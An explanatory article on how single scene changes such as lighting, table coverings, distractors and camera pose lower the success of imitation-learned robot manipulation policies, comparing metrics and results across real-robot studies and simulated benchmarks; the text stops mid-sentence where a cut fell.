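# Which scene changes break imitation-learned robot manipulation policies

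## What is a factor-of-variation study, and what does it measure?

A factor-of-variation study measures how far a trained robot's success rate falls when researchers change one factor of variation, a property of the scene such as the lighting, the table covering or the camera position, while keeping the task the same. These studies belong to the field of robot manipulation, which Bai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation*, define as a robot's ability to perceive its surroundings, plan a task and act physically on objects, for instance by grasping or moving them. Most of the robots in these studies learned their task from recorded demonstrations. Such a robot can succeed nine times in ten in the scene where it learned, but far less often after somebody turns the camera or lays a cloth on the table.

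### How a robot learns to pick up a can

A robot arm faces a kitchen counter with a soft-drink can on it, and its written instruction is "pick pepsi can". Engineers once wrote the rules for such a motion by hand. A visuomotor policy instead uses a learned function that takes camera images, often together with readings from the arm's joints, and outputs the next small motion. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy of this type that Google built for mobile robots in office kitchens. It takes the instruction and the six most recent images, each 300 by 300 pixels. Three times a second, it outputs seven numbers for the arm (position, rotation and gripper opening), three for the wheeled base, and a choice between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping.

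The policy learns this function through imitation learning, or training on demonstrations of the task. Brohan and colleagues collected about 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. It treats the demonstrations as pairs of an observation and the action the demonstrator took next, and adjusts the policy π to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. In symbols, training minimises the average of −log π(a | i, x), where a is the demonstrator's action, i is the instruction and x is the images.

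The loss formula has no term for the can, so a policy can lower its loss by using any image feature that helps predict the demonstrator's action, such as the can itself, the edge of the counter, or a toaster that stood beside the can in every recording. As long as the toaster stays in the same place, a policy that relies on it will look as competent as one that relies on the can.

A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2 or OpenVLA, is a visuomotor policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, a network trained on large collections of images and text before any training on robot data. RT-1 is not a VLA in this sense because it has only 35 million parameters and its image and language encoders were pretrained separately. *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* (2025) cites both kinds of model as evidence that a single large policy trained on mixed data handles new variations of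 familiar tasks better.

### One change at a time

Researchers train a policy, freeze its parameters, and record its success rate in the training scenes. They then change one factor and measure the success rate again. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, use test scenes with the same setup as the training scenes, except that one factor takes a new value. For the can, this means keeping the same counter, lamps, camera and instruction, but covering the counter with a sheet of patterned paper. If the robot starts to miss, the cause is either the paper or chance, since the paper is the only systematic difference.

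These tests are easy to repeat in simulation. Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pretrained vision models in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?* They trained 60 policies on top of each model (ten tasks, two camera angles, three random seeds), then ran every policy, without further training, in ten altered versions of its scene, for a total of 9,000 tests. On a physical robot, someone has to put the objects back after each attempt, so studies run fewer trials. Xie and colleagues ran 12 for each factor value they tested, two in each of six picking tasks.

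The "training scene" is rarely one fixed arrangement. Xie and colleagues shuffled the objects between trials, and Brohan and colleagues varied object placement, the time of day and the robot's position even when they tested familiar instructions. A baseline success rate therefore already includes some ordinary variation. An experiment also tests only particular new values of a factor, called perturbations. For example, one striped tablecloth is a perturbation of table texture, and a result for "table texture" is an average over the cloths or papers the researchers happened to choose.

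### Points lost and share lost

Xie and colleagues measure the fall in success as the generalization gap, P_T − P_F, where P_T is the success rate in the training scenes and P_F is the rate after a change to factor F. An alternative is the relative drop, (P_T − P_F) / P_T, which gives the share of the original success rate lost after the change. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024), a simulated benchmark with 20 tasks and 14 perturbation factors, ranks policies by percentage change.

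The choice between these measures can reverse a comparison. Suppose a new tablecloth reduces one policy's success rate from 90% to 60% and another's from 30% to 15%. Theultimately weaker policy is more robust by the generalization gap, because it loses 15 points while the stronger one loses 30. The stronger policy is more robust by the relative drop, because it loses a third of its successes while the weaker one loses half. Someone who only needs the can picked up from that tablecloth would choose the stronger policy, since it still succeeds 60% of the time.

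The gap favors weak policies because it can never exceed the baseline success rate. A policy that succeeds 15% of the time cannot lose 20 points, and one that never succeeds has a perfect gap of zero. The relative drop removes this advantage but is noisy when the baseline is low. One additional failed grasp lowers the score by a third when the baseline is three successes in twelve trials, compared with an eleventh when it is eleven successes.

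For a single policy with a single baseline, all the measures rank the factors in the same order because every factor starts from the same P_T. The measures can disagree when a study compares policies or averages over tasks. If the two pairs of figures above came from two tasks instead of two policies, the average relative drop would be about 42%, while the relative drop in the average success rate (from 60% to 37.5%) would be 37.5%.

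Burns and colleagues scored robustness to distractors, objects that the task does not involve, by averaging success over scenes with one, three and nine of them. They note that such an average favours models that were already strong in training. When they plotted success against the number of distractors instead, success fell less for several vision models trained without labels on ordinary photographs than for R3M and VIP, which were designed for robots and had done better in the unaltered scenes.

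### What a scene change alters

Pumacay and colleagues define their perturbations as covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the robot's observations, p(x), changes between training and test, but the distribution of correct actions for a given observation, p(y | x), does not. None of the recordings show the can on a striped cloth, but a person who saw it there would guide the arm just as before. It would not be covariate shift if the owner now wanted the can pushed against the wall but left the instruction unchanged. The images would be the same but the right action would differ, so no improvement in reading images would help.

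Covariate shift, however, covers changes that pose quite different problems for a policy. To separate them, let g be the geometry of the scene (where the can, the counter and the arm are), v its visual appearance (colours, textures, light) and c the pose of the camera (its position and direction). The image is a function x = R(g, v, c). The right motion of the arm depends, to a good approximation, on g alone.

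**Appearance** factors change v. They include lighting, wallpaper, the counter's covering, and distractors that stay out of the arm's way. These factors change the image but not the right motion, so a policy that ignored v altogether would pass every such test. But whether a policy may ignore a property depends on the task. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) recolour the blocks in a simulated workspace. The new colours should make no difference when the robot has to push a block to a corner, but they determine what it should do when it has to gather the blocks that match a coloured region. Similarly, a can's colour is irrelevant to "pick up the can" but determines whether it is the right can for "pick up the red can".

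**Camera pose** changes c. The can has not moved and the arm should follow the same path, but positions in the image now correspond to different places on the counter. For example, if a camera looks straight down on a strip of counter one metre wide and its image is 300 pixels across, each pixel covers about 3.3 mm. Moving the camera 5 cm to the left shifts the can 15 pixels to the right in the image. A policy that learned a fixed link between pixel columns and places on the counter will then reach 5 cm to the right of the can.

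A moved camera also fits the definition of covariate shift poorly. On a bare counter, the same image could come from the old camera with a can on the right or from the new camera with a can in the middle, and the correct action differs between the two. The counter's edge and the robot's arm are usually in view and show where the camera is, but training with a camera that never moves doesn't teach a policy to use them. Pumacay and colleagues group camera pose with table colour and wall texture under "background", which makes sense as a list of things that are not task objects, but these changes have very different remedies. No geometric correction exists for a striped tablecloth, whereas *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?* points out that images with depth measurements allow a three-dimensional reconstruction that is naturally robust to camera pose.

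**Object position** changes g, and with it the right motion. If the can is 20 cm further left, the arm has to reach 20 cm further left. Formally this is still covariate shift, since the correct action for each new image is the one a demonstrator would have given it in training. But the policy must now respond to the change rather than ignore it, and may have to produce a movement that occurs in none of its demonstrations. Changing the table's height has the same effect. Changing an object's size has partly the same effect, since when Pumacay and colleagues rescale an object, they also rescale or shift the points through which their scripted demonstrator moves the arm.

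Toyer and colleagues give some evidence that the division matters in practice. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as adding randomly rotated, shifted and recoloured copies of the training images, made their policies invariant to a narrow range of perceptual changes but did not help them generalise to scenes that required substantially different behaviour.

Some changes fall outside this scheme. A heavier can may need a firmer grip even though it looks the same, and rewording an instruction changes neither the image nor the correct motion. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) groups changes more broadly as visual, semantic or behavioural, and reports that current VLAs struggle with several types of semantic change despite pretraining on internet-scale text.

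### Where the method came from

Around 2020, findings about scene changes mostly appeared as side results in papers on other subjects. In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) wanted to show that a robot could adapt to new conditions with a little extra training, so they first had to find conditions in which it performed poorly. Their policy had learned to grasp by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), not by imitation, and it succeeded in 86% of attempts on their test objects. Ordinary household lamps and a plain new colour on the work surface made no difference. Success fell to 31% with a bright halogen lamp shining along the surface, and to 50% with a black-and-white checkerboard glued to the bottom of the workspace.

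Julian and colleagues made each change more severe until the policy broke, so the sizes of the drops reflect where they stopped and do not show that lighting is a harder factor than background. It is more informative that the robot often grasped at the edges of the squares on the checkerboard. A success rate records only whether the robot lifted the object. It does not distinguish a clumsy grasp from a mistaken target, or either of these from goal misgeneralization, which is competent behaviour aimed at something other than the intended goal.

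Toyer and colleagues' benchmark, from the same year, was more systematic. People gave all the demonstrations for a task from one fixed starting state, and each test variant randomised a different aspect of the world: the colours of the blocks, their shapes, the layout, the number of blocks, or the friction. Another variant combined all the changes that applied to the task. However, the world was two-dimensional and contained coloured squares, stars and circles, so it was very different from a real scene such as a kitchen counter lit by a lamp.

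*KitchenShift*, by Xing, Gupta and colleagues, applied the idea to a realistic simulated kitchen in 2021. They trained policies from camera images on demonstrations of a task with several stages, then changed the kitchen and tested the policies without retraining. The methods they tried were not robust to visual changes, such as lighting and camera view, or to changes in the state of the kitchen, such as an object's orientation. They offered the procedure as a protocol for testing other methods, and Burns and colleagues rebuilt its texture and lighting changes to compare vision models. Pumacay and colleagues count seven factors, three tasks and five models in KitchenShift. Xie and colleagues, whose simulator Factor World has eleven factors, add that KitchenShift has fewer than ten settings for each factor. It could therefore show that policies were fragile to several separate factors, but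 it tested only a few settings of each.

Researchers were slower to separate the factors in tests on real robots. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-1 carried out 97% of more than 200 familiar instructions, 83% of 30 tasks with distractors and 59% of 22 tasks with new backgrounds. The last figure mixes several changes, because some of those trials took place in different kitchens, with different lighting and surroundings, and others on different counter surfaces, including one covered with a patterned tablecloth. Xie and colleagues objected that such findings lack specificity, since a robot may fail at a new countertop because the surface looks different or because it is at a different height. Putting patterned paper on the old countertop changes only its look.

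## Which factors broke the first real-robot policy tested this way?

When Xie and colleagues tested a real robot on five factors in 2023, new patterned paper on the work surface and new camera angles lowered its success rate the most, from 91.7% to 52.8% and 45.8% respectively. New backgrounds, lighting and distractors each lowered it by 3 to 11 percentage points. The team then ran a larger version of the experiment in simulation and found a similar order, except that new backgrounds lowered success more than lighting and distractors did.

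### Five changes to one robot

Xie and colleagues trained the policy, which had the RT-1 architecture, on more than 115,000 human demonstrations collected on mobile robots with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera in the head. The demonstrations covered 13 skills and over 100 objects, at three tables in three locations. About 35% came from the setting later used for testing, and the rest showed the robot doing other things elsewhere, such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. The team tested only picking, the skill with the most data.

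In the tests, the robot stood at a cabinet and used its top as a work surface, with an acrylic wall separating the workspace from the office behind it. Each instruction named an object, such as a Pepsi can, a water bottle or a bag of crisps, and the robot had to pick it out from several others. The training scene already contained distractors, so the distractor test replaced them with unfamiliar ones and did not measure the effect of adding clutter to an empty table.

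| Factor | What the researchers changed | New values | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 91.7% |
| Background | Patterned paper on the acrylic wall | 3 | 88.9% |
| Lighting | Bright LED lamps with coloured filters, which gave new hues and shadows | 2 | 83.3% |
| Distractors | Unfamiliar objects in place of the usual distractors | 3 | 80.6% |
| Table texture | Patterned paper on the cabinet top | 3 | 52.8% |
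| Camera orientation | The direction of the robot's head | 2 | 45.8% |

Each new value had 12 trials, so a factor with three values had 36 trials and a factor with two had 24. The background result therefore corresponds to 32 successes in 36 trials and the distractor result to 29 in 36, a difference of three trials. The order of the three mild factors could easily change if the trials were repeated. The two severe factors had much lower success rates, with 19 successes in 36 trials for the table and 11 in 24 for the camera.

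Xie and colleagues attribute the camera result to every demonstration having used the same head pose. The robot's wheeled base started each demonstration from a random position, so the can must have appeared at many places in the image and at various distances. But driving the base moves the camera and the arm together, so the angle between the camera and the rest of the robot stayed the same. A fixed link between image and arm movement therefore held until the testers turned the head.

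This explanation is plausible, but the robot trials did not test it directly. A direct test would require a second policy that differs only in being trained on demonstrations with many head poses.

### The same paper on the wall and on the table

The comparison between background and table texture is the cleanest in the study, because Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper for both. Compared with the baseline rate, the paper caused about one extra failure in 36 trials when it hung on the wall and about 14 when it lay on the cabinet top, where the objects stood.

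One possible reason is that paper on the table touches the can in the image, so the policy has to find the can's outline against it, and shapes in the pattern may look like objects. The robot in Julian and colleagues' experiment seems to have had this problem when it tried to grasp the edges of checkerboard squares. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives further support by separating the real-robot table results by type of covering. Unfamiliar plain colours lowered success by 4% on average and unfamiliar patterns by 25%. If the policy had simply needed the table to look familiar, plain new colours should have lowered success by more than 4%.

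Xie and colleagues instead point to their training demonstrations, which varied more in background than in lighting or distractors. They suggest that this is why new backgrounds did so little harm.

This explanation fits table texture less well. When choosing which factors to change in pairs, Xie and colleagues say that table texture, distractors and background varied most in the robot's training data. Yet table texture was the second most damaging of the five factors. Perhaps the tables varied more than the lighting but still far too little, since there were only three. Nobody can check whether the less varied factors did more damage without a measure of how much each one varied in the data.

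The contrast between wall and table may not hold in general. Li and colleagues reprint the real-robot drops for two RT-1 policies, and the only stated difference between them is that one was trained with image augmentation (random crops and colour changes applied to the training images). One policy's drops are exactly those in the table above, where new table textures did far more damage than new backgrounds. For the other policy, new table textures and new backgrounds each caused a drop of 16.7 points.

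It is unclear which policy produced which results. Xie and colleagues attribute their main figures to the policy trained with both kinds of augmentation, whereas Li and colleagues list the same drops under the policy trained with no augmentation. Presumably one of the two publications swapped the labels. Either way, turning the camera was the most damaging change for both policies, with drops of 45.8 and 37.5 points, so the camera result is more reliable than the paper result.

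### The larger experiment in simulation

Some changes, such as raising the table, are awkward to make on a real robot. Xie and colleagues therefore built Factor World, a simulated benchmark with 19 tasks and 11 factors. They based it on Meta-World, an existing set of manipulation tasks in which the same table always stands in the same place against the same background. Factor World can vary:

- the texture, size, shape and starting position of the objects
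- the textures of the table and the background
- the lighting and the distractors
- the camera pose, the table's position and the arm's starting pose

The published experiments cover seven of the factors on three of the tasks: moving a block to a goal, moving a block from one bin to another, and opening a door. Xie and colleagues left out object size and shape because their demonstrations came from scripted programs, and it is hard to write a script that can handle any object. They left out the arm's starting pose because a user can normally control it. They varied the objects' positions in every episode as part of the ordinary scene. This matches a real workplace, where people don't put objects back in exactly the same spot, but it means that the ordering contains no result for object position.

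In simulation, the team also used a small convolutional network trained with plain behaviour cloning instead of RT-1. Its image encoder has four layers and takes 84 by 84 pixel images. They trained it on 2,000 demonstrations for the block-to-goal task and 1,000 for each of the others, collected from between 5 and 100 training environments, each with its own value for every factor. For each factor, they drew 100 new values and measured the generalization gap, averaged over the three tasks and five training runs per task.

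The tests used new values that did not appear in training. For example, 81 of the 162 texture images were for training and the other 81 for testing, and 100 of the 170 distractor objects were for training and the other 70 for testing.

In simulation, camera position and table texture were again among the hard factors, and lighting, distractors and backgrounds were among the easier ones. The simulator also added two factors missing from the robot trials, object texture and table position. New object textures were about as hard as new camera positions. They pose a different problem from new table textures because the policy has to recognise the object it must grasp. New table positions, which included changes in height, were about as hard as new table textures.

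The difficulty rankings from the robot and the simulation differ on backgrounds, which were the easiest of the five factors on the robot but harder than both distractors and lighting in Factor World. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the varied backgrounds in the robot's training data. The design of the simulation fits that explanation. Each new training environment brought one new value of every factor, so the simulated policy had seen no more backgrounds than lighting conditions.

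The same factor names also covered different changes on the robot and in the simulator. On the robot, "background" meant paper on an upright wall. In the simulator it apparently meant the floor, since the project page of Xie, Lee and colleagues lists a floor texture and no separate background. For lighting, the simulator varied the strength of ambient and diffuse light within a fixed range, whereas the robot tests used coloured lamps and new shadows. Any of these differences could move a factor up or down the ranking by a place or two.

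### How the size of a change affects its rank

The harm from a new camera position depends on how far the camera moves. For the ordering above, Xie and colleagues drew camera and table positions from within 2.5 cm of the centre along each axis. These shifts are small compared with the simulated table, which measures 70 cm by 40 cm.

They then widened the range to 5 cm and 7.5 cm for both training and testing, though the table's height varied somewhat less. As the radius grew in these equal steps, the generalization gap roughly doubled for both the camera and the table. This may be partly because a range three times as wide in each of three directions contains 27 times the volume, so the same number of training cameras covers it much more thinly. Xie and colleagues advise keeping the camera and table as still as possible, and expecting to need many more examples if they have to move.

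The result also means that the ranking depends on how much each factor was varied. New table positions tied with new table textures when the table moved by up to 2.5 cm, but over a wider range they would presumably have been harder. Table movement and texture changes have no common unit, so the tie applies only to the ranges and textures tested. The same limit applies to the robot's camera, which the team tested at only two new angles.

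### Other tasks and other policies

The real-robot ranking comes from one skill and one architecture. Li and colleagues later rebuilt the tabletop in a simulator and tested the same five factors on two RT-1 policies, one without augmentation and one with it. Ted Xiao worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent. The simulated tasks were picking up a Coke can and moving one object near another. On average, camera pose changed the success rate most, by 47 percentage points for one policy and 39 for the other. Table texture came second, at 14 and 19 points, and the other three factors each changed it by 5 to 13 points.

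These averages support the original order at the top, but they treat a rise in success the same as a fall. With new backgrounds, for example, the policy without augmentation went from 47% to 53% and 57% on the moving task, and the average counts this as a change of about 8 points. They also hide a disagreement between the tasks. For the same policy, the individual results were as follows:

| Simulated scene | Pick up the Coke can | Move one object near another |
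|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 47% |
| Patterned table | 75% | 20% |
| Camera tilted higher | 28% | 43% |
| Camera tilted lower | 5% | 12% |

Tilting the camera upwards ruined the picking task but barely affected the moving task, which the patterned table harmed much more. Someone who tested only the moving task and only the higher camera angle would have concluded that table texture matters more than the camera. Xie and colleagues' robot trials tested only picking, so they could not have revealed such a reversal.

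More recent policies differ even more in how well they handle a new tablecloth. *Mask World Model* (2026) reports tests on four real-robot tasks, with 20 trials per task for each kind of change. With unfamiliar tablecloths, a policy called GE-ACT succeeded only 3.8% of the time, and the paper's own model succeeded 27.5% of the time. The paper's model did better under new lighting (56.3%) and with objects in new colours (42.5%). *Mask World Model* classes the tablecloth change as "background", the factor that was nearly harmless for Xie and colleagues' robot, but the test matches their table-texture condition. Both papers therefore found that a new table covering did more harm than new lighting, although their factor names make the results look contradictory.

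*RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for policies that perform many tasks, reports the opposite result for the table. Four new table textures and ten new backgrounds lowered success by less than 5%. The policies also tolerated some movement of the external camera, but they often succeeded only when the wrist camera, which is on the arm and moves with the gripper, stayed close to its usual pose. The 2023 robot's camera was in its head, so its trials could not have shown this difference between external and wrist cameras.

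## Why do other benchmarks rank the factors differently?

THE COLOSSEUM, the simulated benchmark from 2024, found that distractors, lighting and the colour of the handled object did the most damage, and that moving the cameras barely affected the two strongest policies. Xie and colleagues found nearly the reverse on their robot, where new camera angles did the most harm and new lighting and distractors did little. Much of the disagreement over the camera arises because the two strongest policies in THE COLOSSEUM use depth measurements to rebuild the scene in three dimensions, which cancels out the camera's movement. The studies also differed in what their training scenes contained and in how large they made each change.

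### Twenty tasks and fourteen factors

Pumacay and colleagues took their 20 tasks from RLBench, a collection of simulated tasks for a single robot arm. The tasks range from closing a laptop lid to stacking cups and emptying a dishwasher. Each model trained on 100 scripted demonstrations per task, with none of the 14 factors changed, and then attempted each task 25 times in each test setting.

Six of the factors are the colour, texture and size of both the target object, which the robot handles, and the receiving object, such as the rack for a wine bottle. Six more concern the surroundings: light colour, table colour, table texture, wall texture, distractors and camera pose. The last two are friction and mass. Objects started in different positions in every episode, so the benchmark, like Factor World, has no separate result for object position.

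The team tested five models:

- R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP each place a small trainable network on top of a frozen image encoder. R3M's encoder learned from first-person videos of people, and MVP's from 4.5 million everyday images.
- PerAct and RVT learn from the robot demonstrations alone, apart from a frozen language encoder, and receive depth as well as colour from each camera.
- VoxPoser uses a large language model to write code that guides the arm. It had no training on the demonstrations and solved only two of the 20 tasks, so it reveals little about imitation learning.

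Pumacay and colleagues summarise the damage as a 30 to 50% loss of success for single factors, and more than 75% for all of them together. The range conceals large differences between policies. Averaging their per-task results for PerAct and RVT over all 20 tasks gives these success rates:

| Change to the scene | PerAct | RVT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Distractors | 27.1% | 18.8% |
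| Target colour | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Table colour | 30.4% | 30.0% |
| Light colour | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Table texture | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Wall texture | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Camera pose | 36.3% | 42.2% |

Distractors cut RVT's successes by more than half and PerAct's by about a fifth. Moving the cameras changed each policy's average by less than two points, which could easily be chance with 25 attempts per task. Pumacay and colleagues trained each model only once, so the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

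PerAct and RVT differ most in their response to changes in the table's appearance. New textures reduce PerAct's successes by a third but don't reduce RVT's, although plain new colours hurt RVT badly. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* found the opposite for RT-1, which handled plain colours well and patterns poorly. PerAct and RVT both use depth input, so it cannot explain why they differ here.

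### How depth cancels a camera movement

A depth camera records a distance for every pixel as well as a colour. Suppose that a pixel in column m and row n has depth d, that the matrix K describes the camera's lens and image size, and that T is the transformation from the camera's position and direction to the robot's workspace. The pixel then shows the point

X = T(d K⁻¹(m, n, 1)ᵀ).

If the camera moves 5 cm to the left, the can appears at a different pixel, but T changes too. The two changes cancel, so X stays at the same place on the counter. Repeating the calculation for every pixel of every camera gives a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space.

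PerAct sorts these points into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells that covers one cubic metre, so each cell is 1 cm wide. Each cell records whether it is occupied and its colour. The policy then chooses the cell the gripper should move to next. RVT instead renders new images of the point cloud from virtual cameras, marks the most likely destination in each image, and combines the marks into a point in space. In both designs, the network's view of the scene stays fixed when the real cameras move.

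The calculation only works if T describes the camera's new pose. On their real robot, Pumacay and colleagues recalibrated the camera each time they moved it, so the depth-based policies receive pose information that R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP never get. If the camera were knocked 5 cm sideways and not recalibrated, the whole reconstructed scene would shift by 5 cm and the gripper would miss. The result shows only that these policies tolerate a known camera movement.

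Moving the camera can cause failures even when its new position is known, because it sees different surfaces and leaves different gaps in the point cloud. This may be why RVT's success rate at moving a clothes hanger fell from 80% to zero, though it also fell to zero under new lighting and new table colours.

In the earlier image notation, x = R(g, v, c), reconstruction removes the camera pose c but keeps the appearance v, because every cell or point still has a colour. Changing a red can to blue therefore changes the input to PerAct, just as it would for RT-1. A distractor also fills cells that were empty in every demonstration.

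### How strong is the evidence for this explanation?

Pumacay and colleagues list camera pose among the most damaging factors for R3M-MLP and MVP-MLP, alongside colour, texture and lighting. The contrast with PerAct and RVT fits the explanation well, but it rests on very low success rates. Averaged over the 20 tasks, R3M-MLP succeeded 2.9% of the time in unchanged scenes and 0.8% with moved cameras. More than half of that drop came from one task, closing a box.

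When the cameras moved, MVP-MLP's overall success rate fell from 3.4% to 2.6%. Its success rate fell from 40% to 12% for closing the box but rose for closing the laptop and turning on the oven. The image-based models also differ from PerAct and RVT in their pretraining and in how they predict actions, so the type of input is only one of several possible causes.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Point Cloud Matters*. They trained imitation policies on the same demonstrations with the same settings, and changed only the input and the encoder needed to read it. Policies given point clouds were considerably more robust to new camera views and visual changes than policies given colour images, with or without depth.

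Adding depth to the image as a fourth channel did not reliably help, even in familiar scenes. With one type of policy, it raised average success from 32% to 34% for one image encoder and lowered it from 23% to 15% for another. A network that receives depth as a channel still has to compute each pixel's position in space, whereas a point cloud provides those positions directly.

*Point Cloud Models Improve Visual Robustness in Robotic Learners* (2024) found the same pattern in policies trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Policies that received colour and depth images dropped to 0% success once the camera tilted or turned by more than about 5.7°. Policies that received point clouds kept working after much larger changes, as long as the arm stayed clearly in view. Added distractors affected both groups about equally, which agrees with THE COLOSSEUM's finding that depth does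 not protect against clutter.

Later tests on THE COLOSSEUM itself give partial support. *Cortical Policy* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested RVT-2, RVT's successor, on four COLOSSEUM tasks. RVT-2 succeeded 63.7% of the time with only RLBench's ordinary task variations, 62.7% with moved cameras and 42.3% with new table colours. PerAct, however, dropped from 25% to 9% when the cameras moved. It scored between 2% and 16% under every other single factor, so moving the cameras was not unusually harmful, but it clearly did lower PerAct's success rate on these four tasks.

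### A new colour on a real robot

Pumacay and colleagues also tested PerAct on a real arm with one depth camera in front of it. The four tasks were sliding a block onto a target, placing a chess pawn, putting a square ring on a peg and scooping up a cube with a spatula. Because they 3D-printed the objects, they could change one property at a time, with copies in two other colours and copies that were 20% larger or smaller. A person gave five demonstrations per task, and the team ran three sets of ten attempts per task in each setting.

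Changing the target's colour cut success by 82.6%. Changing its size raised success by 4.34%, a difference small enough to be chance. Pumacay and colleagues report that with a new colour, PerAct often failed to find the right position and angle for grasping the object. They attribute this to its visual perception having been trained only on the robot demonstrations.

This explanation is plausible, since five demonstrations with the same object don't show whether its colour or its shape matters. Xie and colleagues always asked for familiar objects in their robot trials, so target colour could not appear in their ranking.

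Whether changing the target's size is harmless depends on the task. In simulation, new target sizes lowered PerAct's average success rate only slightly, from 38.3% to 35.6% over the 18 tasks with results for this factor. But its success rate at setting up the chess piece fell from 44% to zero.

### A pretrained policy against a specialist

Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum V2*, extended the benchmark to 28 tasks, 16 for one arm and 12 for two arms working together. A faster simulator let them run 200 episodes for each combination of task and change, eight times as many as before. They compared two policies that receive colour images from two external cameras and one or more wrist cameras, without depth:

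- ACT (Action Chunking Transformer) predicts a short sequence of movements at a time. Its image encoder has about 11 million parameters, and the whole policy trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations.
- π0.5 is a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its image encoder has about 400 million parameters, and it had already trained on images and text from the web and on other robot data.

Both trained on 100 unperturbed demonstrations per task. These were the average results:

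| | ACT, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, one arm | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unchanged scenes | 29.2% | 44.5% | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| Average drop under visual changes | 28.6% | 29.1% | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Drop with randomized starting poses | 21.8% | 40.9% | 12.9% | 51.4% |

The policy that did worse in unchanged scenes was thus more robust to visual changes. Part of its advantage may come from how the drops were measured. Morgan and colleagues chart the effect of each change in unnormalised success rates, which suggests that they report the visual drops in percentage points. This favours weak policies, which have fewer points to lose. Leaving out tasks with a baseline below 10% reduced this problem but did not remove it.

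They suggest that π0.5 resists visual changes better because of its pretraining and its larger image encoder. The experiment cannot separate these two causes from each other, since ACT had neither, or from differences in how the two policies trained on the benchmark. ACT processed 256 examples at each training step and π0.5 processed four. Over all of training, counting repeats, ACT processed about 17 times as many examples as π0.5 on the one-arm tasks and about 59 times as many on the two-arm tasks.

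Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that these unequal set-ups may have contributed to ACT's higher success in unchanged scenes, though they followed standard practice for each model. They also say that ACT may have overfitted to the benchmark's tasks, or that the larger π0.5 may have needed more demonstrations. Light training could also have helped π0.5 keep more of what it had learned before, in which case it would explain both the model's low baseline and part of its robustness.

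*Colosseum V2* treats the objects' starting poses as a factor, which the first benchmark did not. Randomizing them hurt both policies, and π0.5's success rate on the two-arm tasks fell by about half. Pretraining on web images apparently helps a policy recognize a cup on an unfamiliar table, but helps much less with the movements needed when the cup is somewhere else. Morgan and colleagues suspect that success fell more on two-arm tasks because they demand more spatial reasoning, and because the policies controlled joint angles in those tasks instead of the gripper's position.

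*BridgeVLA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines pretraining and depth. It feeds re-rendered views of a point cloud, like those in RVT, to a pretrained vision-language model with extra training in marking named objects in ordinary pictures. Its average success on THE COLOSSEUM was 64.0%, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier method. The gain is small compared with the gap between ACT and π0.5, and it reflects the new architecture as well as the pretraining.

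### The same factor, a different change

Part of the disagreement between the rankings comes from differences in training rather than in the policies' input, most clearly for distractors. In THE COLOSSEUM, the training scenes contained only the task's objects, and the testers then added household items from a set of 78. Xie and colleagues' robot had practised ignoring clutter during training, but PerAct and RVT had not.

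Policies trained in tidy scenes can still cope with distractors, however. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, distractors lowered RVT's score from 41.0% to 13.3% but RVT-2's only from 63.7% to 60.4%. RVT-2 uses a view of the whole scene to choose a region, then a close-up of that region to choose the movement. The close-up excludes distractors outside the region, which may explain the smaller drop.

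The two studies also changed the lighting differently. Xie and colleagues used bright lamps in their robot trials, whereas Pumacay and colleagues drew the red, green and blue strength of three lamps from a range between 0 and 0.5, and values near zero almost switch a lamp off. A benchmark that includes near-darkness will rank lighting as more harmful than one that does not.

THE COLOSSEUM shifted its front and shoulder cameras by up to 0.1 along each axis and rotated them by up to 0.05, presumably in metres and radians (10 cm and about 3°). That shift is four times the 2.5 cm that Xie and colleagues used for their main simulated ranking. Yet it hardly affected PerAct and RVT, so the form of the input mattered more than the size of the change in this comparison.

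A team can therefore choose which factor to vary in its demonstrations by starting from the study whose policy and training scenes most resemble its own. For a robot that acts directly on colour images from a fixed camera, Xie and colleagues' results support varying camera pose and table covering first. For a robot with calibrated depth cameras and demonstrations recorded on a tidy table, the results from THE COLOSSEUM support varying object colours and clutter. For a pretrained policy such as π0.5, it may be more useful to vary the objects' starting positions than their surroundings.

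## Which changes still break large pretrained policies?

Large pretrained policies fail most often when researchers move the third-person camera or start the arm in an unfamiliar pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models (VLAs) in simulation, and each of these two changes lowered the success rate by about 60 percentage points on average. New lighting lowered it by about 30 points on average, but the effect was slight for some policies and severe for others. The best policies of late 2026 have recovered much of this loss, although most of them are still sensitive to camera position.

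### Ten policies and seven factors

LIBERO is a collection of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. *RoboLab* points out that policies are often trained and tested in nearly identical LIBERO scenes, so a high score there is weak evidence of how a policy will perform in new conditions. The ten policies that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded between 76.5% and 97.6% of the time in the unchanged scenes.

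These policies are far larger than RT-1. OpenVLA's language model alone, for example, has 7 billion parameters, while all of RT-1 has 35 million. OpenVLA had also trained on more than 970,000 robot recordings before it trained on LIBERO.

Fei and colleagues changed one of seven factors at a time:

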